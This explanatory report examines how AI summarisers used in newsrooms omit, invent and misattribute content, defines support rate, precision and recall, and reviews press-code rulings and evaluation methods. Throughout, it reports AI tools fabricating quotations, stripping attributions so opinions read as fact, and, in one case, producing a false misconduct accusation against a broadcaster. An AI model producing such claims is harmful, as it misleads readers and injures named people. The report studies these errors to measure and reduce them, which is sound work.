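# Omission, Precision and Hallucination in AI Summaries Used for News: How to Measure and Weight Each Error

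## What newsroom summarisers do, and what precision, recall and hallucination mean

An AI summariser is a program that writes a short account of a long text or recording. Almost all current ones use large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to write new text on request. Journalists use summarisers on material that takes hours to read or watch, such as council meetings, court filings and parliamentary debates. A reporter may use the summary to decide what to cover, or even write from it without reading or watching the original, so an error in the summary can lead to mistakes in the news.

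A common argument about these tools is that a summary may omit relevant material but must not invent content or attribute words to the wrong person. Testing that argument requires counting omissions separately from inventions and misattributions, but researchers do not always use the terms for these measurements consistently. For example, they use "precision", a central term in the field, for at least two different quantities.

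Concern about invented facts arose with the move from extractive summarisers, which copy whole sentences from the original, to abstractive ones, which write new sentences. Five media organisations from Germany, India, Switzerland and Sweden examined both kinds for JournalismAI's *Connecting users to quality journalism with AI-powered summaries*, a study that predates today's models. They set the abstractive kind aside for the time being because it would "make up facts". Language models normally summarise by writing new sentences, and they do it far better than the systems of that period, but unlike extractive summarisers they can still produce a sentence with no basis in the original.

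### Three uses

Newsrooms use summaries in three ways, which carry different risks. An *alert* points a reporter to a possible story. Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories* (2026) describes one such system, the Public Meeting Monitor, run by the US public broadcaster Connecticut Public. When a participating town uploads a meeting to YouTube, the monitor transcribes the audio, analyses the discussion with prompts written by the newsroom, and posts up to three potentially newsworthy items to an internal messaging channel. Reporters then do their own interviews and checks. The station's investigative editor says two of its highest-engagement stories of the year began as tips from the monitor.

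A *background brief* is a document the reporter draws on when writing. City Bureau, a Chicago journalism organisation, coordinates a network of "Documenters", residents paid to attend and record local government meetings. City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) describes a memo they read beforehand, which covers the public body's background, regular speakers, recent topics and jargon. AI drafts the memo from an archive of more than 15,000 past observations, and human editors correct and finalise it. City Bureau does not intend it as an exhaustive summary, but a Documenter who has read it will probably carry its names and its account of past disputes into their own notes.

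The remaining use is the *published summary*, which goes to readers. Civic Sunlight sends residents of about twenty towns a newsletter on their council meetings, with time-stamped links to the video. Columbia Journalism Review reported that no part of the newsletter is written by a human. Other publishers have an editor check at least some summaries first. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026) describes the Tucson Daily Brief, an Arizona site whose publisher reads each AI-drafted meeting report against the transcript before approving it. Nobody reads the assembled text of the site's morning roundup before it goes out. Published summaries already have a large audience. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which an average of 20% of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

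The same software can have several uses, depending on what it produces and who reads it. Assembly, a tool from the newspaper group Hearst, emails reporters when a chosen keyword appears in a meeting transcript. It also writes summaries and answers questions about what a council member said, according to INMA's *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*. The use of a brief can also change, since a reporter in a hurry can paste it into a story.

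### Claims and the ways they go wrong

The *source* is the document, transcript or set of documents that the summary condenses. A *claim* is the smallest statement in the summary that a person can check on its own. A sentence is too large a unit because part of it can be right and part wrong. For example, under the annotation rules in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, a sentence reporting that Sarah presented a budget and that the team postponed a launch contains two facts, and annotators judge each separately.

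A *hallucination* is a claim that the source does not support, whether or not it is true. In newsroom material, hallucinations are often subtler than outright invention. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked three AI tools about 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. The tools fabricated some quotations, but more often they added confident descriptions that the documents did not contain, such as that an article addressed a general audience.

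*Misattribution* means assigning a statement, position or quotation to someone who did not express it. This report counts it as a kind of hallucination, in line with *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), which lists misattributing a fact alongside inventing one. The words may be genuine, but the source does not support attributing them to that speaker. This matters in political reporting, where the news is often who said something.

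*Attribution loss* occurs when a summary presents a named person's opinion as fact. Hagar and colleagues, who proposed the term, describe a summary that turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. They also treat this as hallucination, and strictly they are right, since the source supports only the claim that the senator said so. It still needs a separate count, because a checker who searches the transcript for the statement will find it there and may pass it.

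An *omission* is a relevant fact in the source that the summary leaves out. The fact must be relevant because every summary leaves out most of its source. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a post on evaluating generated text, Reiter restricts the term to important information and adds that unimportant material can make a text less useful.

A *meaning-changing omission* leaves a summary whose statements are all true but give a false impression. Suppose a council approves a housing scheme on condition that the developer first cleans up the soil, and the summary reports the approval without the condition. The reader comes away believing that building can start. Such an omission has much the same effect on the reader as a false claim, which weakens the argument that omissions are tolerable.

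*Severity* is how much harm an error would do if it reached the reader, graded separately from how often such errors occur. Hagar and colleagues reported how many responses contained a hallucination, then graded each one as mild, moderate or alarming. Their scale runs from questionable superficial details to complete fabrication, so it measures how far a claim strays from the documents rather than how much harm it would do. For example, changing "five votes to four" into "four votes to five" barely alters the text but reverses the result.

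### Support by the source and truth in the world

If hallucination is defined by the source, hallucinated text can still be true. Many writers, including Reiter, instead define hallucination as text that is not true. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, separates the two ideas: hallucination concerns consistency with what the model had to work from, while factuality concerns established knowledge about the world.

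The Tucson Daily Brief, a local news site, publishes county food permits and takes care to distinguish a permit from a restaurant opening. A summariser that reported a permit as an announced opening would be hallucinating, even if the restaurant did open a month later. A summary can also contain an error without hallucinating, if the source itself is wrong. The site's publisher has said that his transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, and a summary that repeats a mangled name is fully supported by the transcript. Likewise, a summary doesn't hallucinate if it attributes a wrong budget figure to the councillor who misstated it.

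Whether human or AI summaries look more reliable can depend on the test. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models across five collections of texts. On one collection, science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checkers looked only at the source, but recovered when checkers consulted outside knowledge. A source-only check penalises added background and fabrication alike. The researchers' explanation is that human writers more often add background on purpose, whereas material that models add is more often fabricated.

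There is still a good case for using the source-based definition when a reporter will rely on the summary. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (Shing, Shivade and colleagues, 2021) argues that, for hospital records, new information with no support in the source makes a summary less transparent, whether or not it is correct. Similarly, a reporter who reads that "the council heard" something needs to be able to find that moment in the source. Checking the source shows whether the council heard a councillor's figure, but the reporter still has to check separately whether the figure was right.

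### The senses of "precision"

The terms precision and recall come from information retrieval. If a search returns ten documents and seven are relevant, its precision is 70%. If the archive held fourteen relevant documents, the search's recall is 50%. A classic search engine returns existing documents, so a result can fail only by being irrelevant. A summariser writes its own statements, which can be either unsupported by the source or supported but unnecessary.

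Researchers who apply the word "precision" to generated text disagree on whether it should include relevance. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) defines factual precision as the share of claims that the evidence supports, with no test of relevance. Shing and colleagues use precision for the share of a summary that is both relevant and faithful to the source. *TracSum* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, also aims for content that is accurate and salient, and measures precision as the share of a summary's claims that follow from a reference summary. Shing and colleagues mention an extreme case that shows the difference. A summary that copies the first three sentences of a document is faithful by definition, but it may be useless.

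Three ratios keep these matters apart:

- *Support rate* = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary. Many papers call this precision or faithfulness.
- *Precision* = claims that are both supported and relevant ÷ all claims in the summary.
- *Recall* = relevant source facts that the summary contains ÷ all relevant facts in the source. Other names for it are coverage and completeness.

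Precision in this sense cannot exceed the support rate, and the gap between them is the share of claims that are true to the source but trivial. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) avoids the ambiguous word "precision" and scores faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, defining conciseness as the share of sentences that relate to a key fact. In its example, a three-sentence summary has one factually correct sentence and two sentences on key facts, and it covers three of four key facts. It scores 33% for faithfulness, 66% for conciseness and 75% for completeness. At least one of the sentences on key facts must be wrong, which a score for relevance alone would not reveal.

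Low precision and hallucination are therefore different faults, and a newsroom can have one without the other. The Philadelphia Inquirer had a problem with low precision when it built Scrape, a tool that searches local sources for newsletter items. According to the Lenfest Institute's *How The Philadelphia Inquirer built Scrape* (2026), the tool's early output tended to be items such as rescheduled meetings and routine road closures. Such items can be accurate and still waste an editor's time. The Inquirer fixed the problem by spelling out what counted as newsworthy, over three or four months of an editor's feedback. Stopping a model from inventing quotations would take a different approach.

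To measure recall, someone must first decide which facts are relevant. The annotators in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* took a human-written minute as the authority on what was worth recording. The Inquirer's team compared Scrape with the tip sheets an editor was already producing by hand, and also looked for items the editor had missed. Which facts are relevant also depends on how the summary will be used. If each of Connecticut Public's three items held a single fact, an alert on a meeting with 20 newsworthy facts could not exceed 15% recall, but that may be enough for a tool meant to prompt a phone call.

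People who make the common argument that a summary may leave things out but must not make things up are accepting low recall and demanding a support rate close to 100%. That standard doesn't exclude trivia, so a summary that accurately reported only road closures would meet it.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a town council meets for three hours and an experienced local editor lists 20 newsworthy facts from the meeting. Three AI tools summarise the meeting. Each newsworthy claim in a summary matches a different fact on the editor's list.

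| | Claims | Supported | Supported and newsworthy | Support rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Summary B | 16 | 14 | 14 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Summary C | 10 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Summary A is short and accurate. Summary B makes two claims that the source does not support, one of which attributes a quotation to the wrong councillor. Somebody at the meeting said those words, but the claim does not count towards recall because the editor's list specified who said them. Summary C contains no hallucination, but half of it is trivia, and it has the lowest precision and recall of the three.

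Ranking the summaries by precision alone would put B well ahead of C, although only B contains a false quotation. B's precision of 87.5% also doesn't show what kind of error it made. If its two unsupported claims were replaced with two accurate remarks about the car park, its precision would still be 87.5%, but its support rate would rise to 100%.

C is plainly worse than A because it has the same support rate but contains fewer useful facts, despite making more claims. The choice between A and B is harder. A reporter who works from A has nothing to retract but misses 12 of the 20 facts. B gives the reporter six more facts but also two unsupported claims, and nothing in the text shows which claims those are.

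## Why invented content is held to be worse than missing content, and the objections

The common argument for preferring Summary A to Summary B has four premises. Readers expect gaps in a summary but not inventions. An invented statement can harm a named person and expose the publisher to a complaint or a libel claim. Other journalists copy it into later stories. One exposed fabrication casts doubt on the rest of the summary. All four premises are broadly true, but each also applies to some omissions.

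### The premises

Someone who asks for a summary of a three-hour meeting expects the writer to leave most of it out, but does not expect invented quotations. Readers also assume, however, that whatever the writer left out matters less than what was kept. Under the US Society of Professional Journalists' *Code* (2024), in wording adopted in 2014, journalists should take "special care" not to misrepresent or oversimplify when summarising a story. The association's members approved a revised code in October 2026, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The August draft of that revision, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), avoids the term "AI" and holds journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they use. On that principle, a publisher cannot blame the software for either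 a careless selection or an invention.

The clearest cases support the premise about injury. A May 2024 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists early newsroom failures with generative AI. In one, MSN.com featured a story that falsely accused an Irish broadcaster of sexual misconduct. A third-party chatbot had produced it by paraphrasing real news stories, which is close to what a summariser does.

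Most large UK newspapers answer to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which rules on complaints under the Editors' Code of Practice. The code requires publishers to take care not to publish "inaccurate, misleading or distorted information". *The Editors' Codebook* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026), the official handbook, collects IPSO's rulings. In one case, the Express & Star accidentally posted a prepared story online reporting that a man had been convicted of supplying drugs. The jury had not yet reached a verdict, and it later acquitted him. IPSO accepted that the publication was accidental but held that this did not make the breach less serious.

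Another ruling concerns a newspaper that relied on somebody else's summary. The Daily Telegraph obtained a leaked government memorandum about a private meeting between Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, and the French ambassador. It reported Sturgeon as saying that she would rather see David Cameron win the general election than Ed Miliband, which her office called categorically untrue. Two well-placed sources had confirmed to the newspaper that the document was authentic, but could not say whether its contents were accurate. The civil servant who wrote it had heard the account from the French consul-general a week after the meeting. IPSO upheld the complaint because the newspaper had published the account as fact without further checks, such as asking the people who were in the room. A reporter who relies on an AI summary without opening the recording is in much the same position,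 with a genuine document whose account of the meeting nobody has checked.

Copying makes such errors worse. An international press agency reported that the technology company Dyson would no longer be a British-registered firm and that Singapore would become its main tax base. Several publications ran the sentence word for word during 2019. When Dyson complained about Mail Online, IPSO found that the publisher had reasonably relied on a statement that so many outlets carried unchallenged, but had breached the code by not offering to correct it. Research reviewed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that newsrooms formally correct only a small fraction of their mistakes, and that mistakes can be repeated in later stories for years even after a correction.

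Omissions also spread, since five reporters who work from the same brief will all lack the same fact. They are easier to repair than false claims, but only if another reporter comes across the missing fact and can add it. To correct a false claim, someone has to doubt it, trace it and remove it from every copy.

The premise about doubt concerns probability. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a tool is good, inventing 1% of its claims, or poor, inventing 20%. Before any check, a given claim has a 10.5% chance of being invented. The reader then checks one claim and finds that the tool made it up. A poor tool is twenty times as likely as a good one to produce that result, so the reader should now be about 95% sure that the tool is poor. The chance that the next claim is invented rises to about 19%.

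Discovering an omission does not cast comparable doubt on a summary's remaining claims, but it does affect what readers can infer when the summary doesn't mention something. Suppose a reporter reads a summary to find out whether anyone objected to a planning application, and knows that the tool missed an objection last month. If the summary mentions no objections, the reporter can no longer infer anything from that. So the premise holds for people who rely on what a summary contains, but not for people who use it to rule something out. Experiments are needed to show how far real readers reason in either way.

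### Lying and misleading

These premises reflect an older moral idea that stating a falsehood is worse than letting someone draw a false conclusion from true statements. Philosophers call the first lying if the speaker knows the statement is false and means to deceive. They call the second misleading. The usual defence of the distinction is that a misled listener contributes to the error. The listener could have asked another question, and can still rely on the speaker's actual words.

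However, readers can also draw conclusions from what a text leaves out. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the example of a teacher who writes a reference for a student seeking a philosophy post and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. Anyone reading the letter concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), argued that misleading is not in general morally better than lying. In one of her cases, a guest with a dangerous peanut allergy asks about her dinner. The cook, who wants to kill her and has used peanut oil, answers truthfully that he put no peanuts in it. The literal truth of his answer hardly seems to improve what he did.

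The distinction is weaker still for AI summaries, because it depends largely on what the speaker intends, and a summariser has no clear intention to deceive in either case. That leaves the effect on the reader and what the publisher ought to have caught. The defence that a listener can ask a follow-up question also depends on the setting. A lawyer cross-examining a witness can follow up, and so can a reporter with the recording open, but someone reading a newsletter on a phone usually won't.

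Press codes mostly treat a true but misleading account like a false one, and generally accept an account that is merely incomplete. The New Zealand Press Council tells publications not to mislead readers deliberately "by commission or omission". Under the Australian Press Council's *The Statement of General and Privacy Principles* (2021), writers must not base opinions on significantly inaccurate material or on the "omission of key facts". The UK code covers inaccurate and misleading material in one clause, with the same duty to correct both. But an omission does not always breach a code. IPSO rejected a complaint against the Argus in Brighton, which had tried and failed to reach an animal welfare campaigner before reporting comments that she had posted publicly and did not dispute.

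### Omissions are harder to see

Critics of the common argument point out that an invented claim gives the checker something to look for. Checking Summary A's eight claims takes eight searches of the transcript, but finding the 12 facts it lacks means going through the whole three hours and deciding what was newsworthy. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, whose medical study critics often cite, make the same point about advice from language models, writing that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

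In February 2026 Reiter, who studies computer-generated text, argued that researchers have neglected omissions partly for this reason. He searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". For EMNLP 2025, another large conference, the counts were 64 and one. An archive of the field's papers from early 2024 held about five times as many on hallucination as on omission, so by his measure the imbalance had grown.

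These counts probably overstate the neglect. Researchers also study missing content under the names coverage, completeness and recall, as FineSurE does, and a search for "omission" would not find all of that work. *IatroBench* (2026), which appeared after the conferences Reiter searched, presents a test of clinical omission that grades the harm of what a model leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. Reiter's broader point does not depend on the counts. A checker can test a claim without knowing much about the subject, but has to understand what the user needs before calling something an omission. One of his students is evaluating language models on a legal task with a company that regards omissions as its biggest problem.

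The reply is that people often skip checks they could make. Reporters use a summary to avoid going through the source, and a reporter with time to check every claim might not need the summary. A quick search also misses some inventions, such as a real quotation attributed to the wrong councillor.

Even so, the objection means that a newsroom should compare the errors that remain after checking. If an editor catches nine in ten inventions and one in ten omissions, then on average 0.2 of Summary B's two unsupported claims would remain, along with 5.4 of its six missing facts. Whether the omissions do more harm depends on which facts are missing. But a newsroom that checks only for inventions should expect most of the remaining errors to be omissions.

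### Omissions that change the meaning

To test whether an omission changes a summary's meaning, we can ask whether adding the missing fact would make a reader take back anything they had concluded. In the housing scheme example, a reader who learns of the soil condition has to give up the belief that building can start. Learning that the council also approved a new bus shelter would not change any of their conclusions.

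A Teesside newspaper reported that a man who had pleaded guilty to controlling prostitutes had "used blackmail to avoid justice". Blackmail had come up in court only as a dropped charge. The newspaper had relied on a contradictory police press release without checking it. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee cites the case as a failure of care over accuracy, given the seriousness of the claim. A summariser given the same release could repeat the error, and a check of the summary against the release might not catch it.

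Adding a denial does not show that an allegation is false, but it turns a stated fact into a disputed claim. The Daily Mail reported, citing confidential sources, that Tony Blair had tried to "wriggle out" of giving evidence to a parliamentary committee. The paper had asked him for comment, printed his denial and made clear that he disputed the account. IPSO did not uphold his complaint. The Telegraph had lost the Sturgeon case after presenting a contested account as fact and not asking the people involved. A summariser that compressed the Mail's story into one sentence and dropped the denial would remove part of what had kept the story within the code.

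A defender of the common argument can accept all this and count meaning-changing omissions as a form of inaccuracy, roughly as the codes do. The argument then still applies to the other omissions. But an evaluator can no longer clear a summary by checking its claims one at a time, because every claim in a misleading summary may pass. Someone also has to check the source for conditions, denials and later reversals that bear on what the summary contains.

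The test also depends on what readers take an omission to mean. A commenter on Reiter's post notes that many healthcare systems treat a service as not performed if nobody documented it. In such a record, almost any relevant omission amounts to a false statement. Official minutes are similar, since people consult them to establish that something did not happen. Leaving an item out of a three-item alert does not imply that it didn't happen, as long as everyone who receives the alert knows it contains only three items.

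### The empty summary

A rule that forbids inventions and tolerates any omission would rank a summary that reads "The council met on Tuesday" above Summary B, a result nobody wants. That one sentence has a support rate of 100%. A blank page also contains no hallucinations, though its support rate is undefined because it makes no claims. Defenders reply that the ban on invention limits how a summariser may do its job, and that the job still has to be done. This is reasonable, but it means that the rule also needs to require a minimum amount of the source's important content, which the slogan leaves out.

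*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in those cases, and three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. A model committed an error of omission if it failed to recommend a necessary action, and an error of commission if it recommended a harmful one. The team scored 31 language models and an imaginary adviser that offered every patient only reassurance, the medical equivalent of a blank page.

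The imaginary adviser could not recommend a dangerous drug, but it still caused potential severe harm in about one case in 3.5, more often than any of the models. The worst model did so in one case in 4.5, and the best in one in 11.5. The real models had a milder form of the same problem, since those that kept to clearly appropriate recommendations tended to miss necessary ones. The most restrained of the 31, o3 mini, recommended every highly appropriate action in only 28.2% of cases, the lowest figure in the study. Safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint. The study tested models from 2025, and current ones may do better, but the trade-off is a reason to be cautious about tuning any tool simply to say less.

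### How far the medical evidence carries over

Reiter uses this study as his main evidence that omissions can be worse than hallucinations. He reports potential serious harm in 23% of cases, with omissions accounting for 76% of it. The paper's own figures are "up to 22.2%" of cases and 76.6% of severely harmful errors. The 22.2% is the worst model's rate, and the best model's was about 9%.

Two other results from Wu and colleagues help interpret the 76.6% figure. Omissions made up 50.2% of harmful errors of all severities, so they clearly outnumber other errors only among the severe ones. They also made up 63.9% of the severe errors of a reference model that picked actions at random. Much of the high share therefore comes from the cases themselves, which offer many chances to miss something vital, and only part of it from how language models behave. In a later version of the paper, the researchers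 add that their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the model had implied it without stating it.

More importantly, the study tested medical advice rather than summaries. An omission was a test or treatment that a good doctor would have recommended but the advice left out, whether or not the case notes mentioned it. An error of commission was bad advice, such as the wrong drug, and did not have to involve an invented fact. So although Reiter presents the result as omissions outnumbering hallucinations, the study compared missing advice with wrong advice. The result is good evidence that missing content can do more harm in some settings, but it is weak evidence of the ratio of omissions to hallucinations in a news brief.

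Errors in medical advice and in news summaries also have different consequences. If a doctor follows advice that leaves out an urgent test, the patient goes without it, and that alone is enough to cause harm. A reporter whose brief lacks a fact still has calls to make, and may learn it from an interviewee or a rival outlet. Poor medical advice affects only the doctor and the patient, but a news summary can also hurt someone outside the exchange, such as a councillor under whose name a false quotation is published.

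The medical comparison is still close for some newsroom tools. An alert system such as Connecticut Public's covers meetings that a reporter may not attend. If it misses the item that mattered, nobody makes a call, much as a patient can go without a referral to a specialist. There may also be no rival outlet to notice the omission.

### Omissions that fall on the same people

A tool might leave out one speaker in ten at every council meeting. If it did so at random, each group of residents would lose about a tenth of its contributions over a year, but if it always left out people who speak through an interpreter, those residents would disappear from the record. Any single summary might still pass the test for changed meaning, because it reports the decision correctly and omits only one speaker, but the whole series would give readers the false impression that these residents never attend.

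Journalists recognise this as a matter of fairness. The New Zealand Press Council requires a fair voice for the opposition view in articles of controversy, though it allows exceptions on long-running issues. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the August draft of the US code replaced the line about giving voice to the voiceless with an instruction to "counter the unfair marginalization of those with less power". Regulators may find such patterns hard to act on. *How selective reporting is undermining trust in journalism*, an opinion article in The European, describes its author's complaint to IPSO about coverage that was factually correct but arranged in a way she considered misleading. She argues that the UK code has no mechanism for political bias that works through selective emphasis or omission. She is describing her own case, and the code does bar misleading material, but an accuracy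 clause is hard to apply to a slant that no single article shows.

Defenders of the common argument have no good reply to this, because they judge summaries one at a time. The fault is in the tool, and an evaluator can find it only by counting who is missing across many summaries. Researchers studying debate summaries have begun to do this for speakers.

### The version that survives

A narrower version of the argument holds up. An invented or misattributed claim is worse than a missing fact if the omission leaves the meaning of the summary intact and the user can recover what is missing. In those cases, the reader expected a gap, nobody is harmed by a false report, and a later writer can add the fact without first having to correct a false claim.

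To recover what a summary omits, a reader needs access to the source, an easy way to find the right place in it, and some reason to look. Time-stamped links to the video, like those in Civic Sunlight's newsletters, provide the first two. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee likewise suggests that newspapers link to original reports and court judgments. A reason to look is harder to provide, but a summary can list the agenda items it does not cover so that readers can see the gaps.

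Even the narrower form of the claim holds only for serious inventions. An AI tool used by Hagar and colleagues produced the statement, unsupported by the documents, that an article addressed a general audience. That error harmed no one, and a reporter might gladly accept it in return for six more newsworthy facts, but would be less likely to accept a false quotation.

An omission that is acceptable for one user can be unacceptable for another. A reporter who is writing about the housing vote with the recording open can recover a missing remark in a minute. But when a tool scans forty meetings a week so that reporters don't have to watch them, they can recover almost none of its omissions in practice, because they open only the recordings it flags.

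## How evaluations measure unsupported claims and missing facts separately

A newsroom whose tool scans forty meetings a week needs to know how often the tool adds unsupported claims and how often it leaves out facts that belong in the summary. Evaluators measure these errors separately. To find unsupported claims, they check each claim in the summary against the source. To find missing facts, they check the summary against a list of facts it should contain.

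### Checking claims against the source

Suppose a summary contains the sentence "Councillor Patel, who chairs the planning committee, said the scheme would bring 200 homes and that work would start in May." An evaluator first splits it into three claims: Patel chairs the committee, Patel said the scheme would bring 200 homes, and Patel said work would start in May. The evaluator then finds the relevant part of the transcript for each claim and judges whether it supports the claim. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable test, which is whether an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document. A claim fails if the document contradicts it or doesn't settle whether it is true. If the transcript shows that a different councillor gave the May date, one of the three claims fails.

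Splitting a summary into claims can itself remove attributions. If the evaluator shortens the last claim to "work will start in May", the transcript supports it and the evaluator doesn't count the misattribution. Evaluators also can't check "she opposed it" without knowing who "she" is and what "it" was, so many rewrite each claim to stand on its own.

Si and colleagues tested how much these steps matter by having a language model rewrite the claims in 12 test collections, either making each one self-contained or breaking it into smaller facts. Neither change moved the average score of any of the ten detectors by more than half a point, so careful splitting seems to do little harm on average. But they scored only whether the final verdict on each original claim was right, and did not look separately at claims about who said what.

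Finding the right passage is harder in a three-hour transcript than in a short news article. A councillor may say that a scheme will cost £4 million and, an hour later, correct the figure to £14 million. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage will pass a summary that says £4 million.

### Listing the facts that should be there

To measure recall, an editor reads the whole transcript and lists the newsworthy facts, preferably before seeing any summary. Someone then marks each fact as present or absent in the summary. People can do this fairly consistently. When three annotators did it for a collection of news summaries that Song and colleagues used to test FineSurE, their agreement score was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

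Agreeing on what belongs on the list is much harder. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for hospital records, treats this as a separate judgment. It learns from clinicians' past summaries which sentences in a patient's notes tend to matter, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and shows a reviewer those that the AI summary does not cover. Keeping more sentences finds more omissions but gives the reviewer more to read. A newsroom could train a similar ranking on an editor's old tip sheets, but the ranking would reflect the editor's habits. If the editor rarely noted residents who spoke through an interpreter, leaving them out of a summary would not count as an omission.

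Many researchers avoid writing a list by using a human-written summary, called a reference, as the standard, but references have gaps too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. Others were hedged remarks recorded as firm statements, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A summariser scored against such a reference gets no credit for including a fact the reference lacks, and it may lose marks for omitting something the reference got wrong.

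Fox and colleagues built their lists from the transcripts instead. A language model extracted the facts and other models checked them. On consultations the team had written itself, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts the writers had listed. Its lists were longer than the human ones, even after the researchers excluded items that were only contextual. A longer list can lower the recall of the same summary, so recall figures from different lists are not comparable.

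Extracting facts is a smaller problem than ranking them. When two models graded the same details by importance, their agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, the two models that graded the final test set reached 0.66. Some of the gain may come from the change of models and details, but it is still a good reason for editors to write down what counts as newsworthy before anyone scores a tool.

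### From word overlap to claim checking

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, was the standard measure for many years. It counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference. Suppose the reference reads "The council approved the housing scheme by five votes to four." A summary that replaces "approved" with "rejected" matches ten of the eleven words, so it scores 91% on the simplest version of ROUGE. "Councillors narrowly backed the new homes" matches only "the" and scores 9%, although it is correct.

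ROUGE also doesn't check the summary against the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) point out in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that if the reference and the summary share an unsupported detail, the match raises the ROUGE score. They examined 50 articles from XSum, a collection of news stories with one-sentence summaries, and found that on average 39% of the words in the human-written summaries did not appear in the article. Much of that will be harmless paraphrase, but ROUGE cannot distinguish paraphrase from invention.

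The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in the same year, compares facts instead of words. Several people summarise the same text, and annotators identify the pieces of information in each summary. Each piece's weight is the number of writers who included it, which serves as a measure of its relevance. A new summary's score is the total weight of its pieces divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of pieces. Annotators originally did all of this by hand, but Reiter notes that later researchers automated it. The method doesn't distinguish true but trivial details from invented ones, because a piece that no writer included has no weight whether it is true or false.

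In 2020, Joshua Maynez and colleagues published the first large study of hallucination in abstractive news summaries. According to Katwe and colleagues, they showed that ROUGE scores do not track faithfulness to the source. Researchers increasingly compared summaries with the source itself, often using models trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

FActScore, from Sewon Min and colleagues in 2023, made claim splitting a common approach. It breaks computer-written biographies into small facts, checks each against Wikipedia, and reports a support rate, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. This rate doesn't measure what a biography leaves out, and it gives every fact equal weight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) extends the approach by ranking claims by importance, so that an error in a key fact counts more than one in a peripheral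 detail. Even with these weights, its scores distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones less clearly than correct answers from wrong ones.

MiniCheck, from Liyan Tang and colleagues in 2024, made it cheaper to check whether a source supports a summary's claims. It uses a fairly small model, trained on synthetic examples, that performed about as well as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. But it too checks only what a summary contains, so it can't detect missing facts.

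FineSurE, also from 2024, measures both unsupported claims and missing facts. To find unsupported claims, a language model assigns each summary sentence, rather than each single claim, to one of nine categories: seven types of factual error, "other error" and "no error". To find missing facts, the model matches a list of key facts to the summary sentences that convey them. Ideally, people write the list, but a model can extract it instead.

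Song and colleagues compared several of these methods with human judgments of factual errors in 2,246 news summaries. For individual summaries, FineSurE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the human judgments, compared with 0.33 for the simplest version of ROUGE. For ranking the nine systems that wrote the summaries, a version of ROUGE based on word pairs had a correlation of 0.947, close to FineSurE's 0.950. A measure can therefore look good at choosing between tools but be a poor guide to whether a particular summary is safe to use.

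### Explanations and split scores

Most of these detectors give only a verdict or a score, which leaves an editor to work out what is wrong. FaithLens, built by Si and colleagues, also writes a short explanation. Its training rewarded explanations that enabled a weaker model to reach the correct verdict. Across the 12 test collections, FaithLens scored 86.4 on a measure that combines how many errors a detector finds with how many of its flags are right, compared with 80.7 for MiniCheck and 86.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a late-2025 model. Running 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and about $15 with GPT-5.2.

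The gap between FaithLens and GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, given the quality of the answer keys. An earlier team found that 9.1% of the examples in the original collections were ambiguous and 6.6% had wrong labels, and Si and colleagues used that team's cleaned version. They also asked people to compare FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. The judges found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, though slightly less readable overall. An informative explanation helps an editor find the disputed passage, but it doesn't prove that FaithLens reached its verdict for the stated reason, because the training rewarded explanations that led another model to the right answer.

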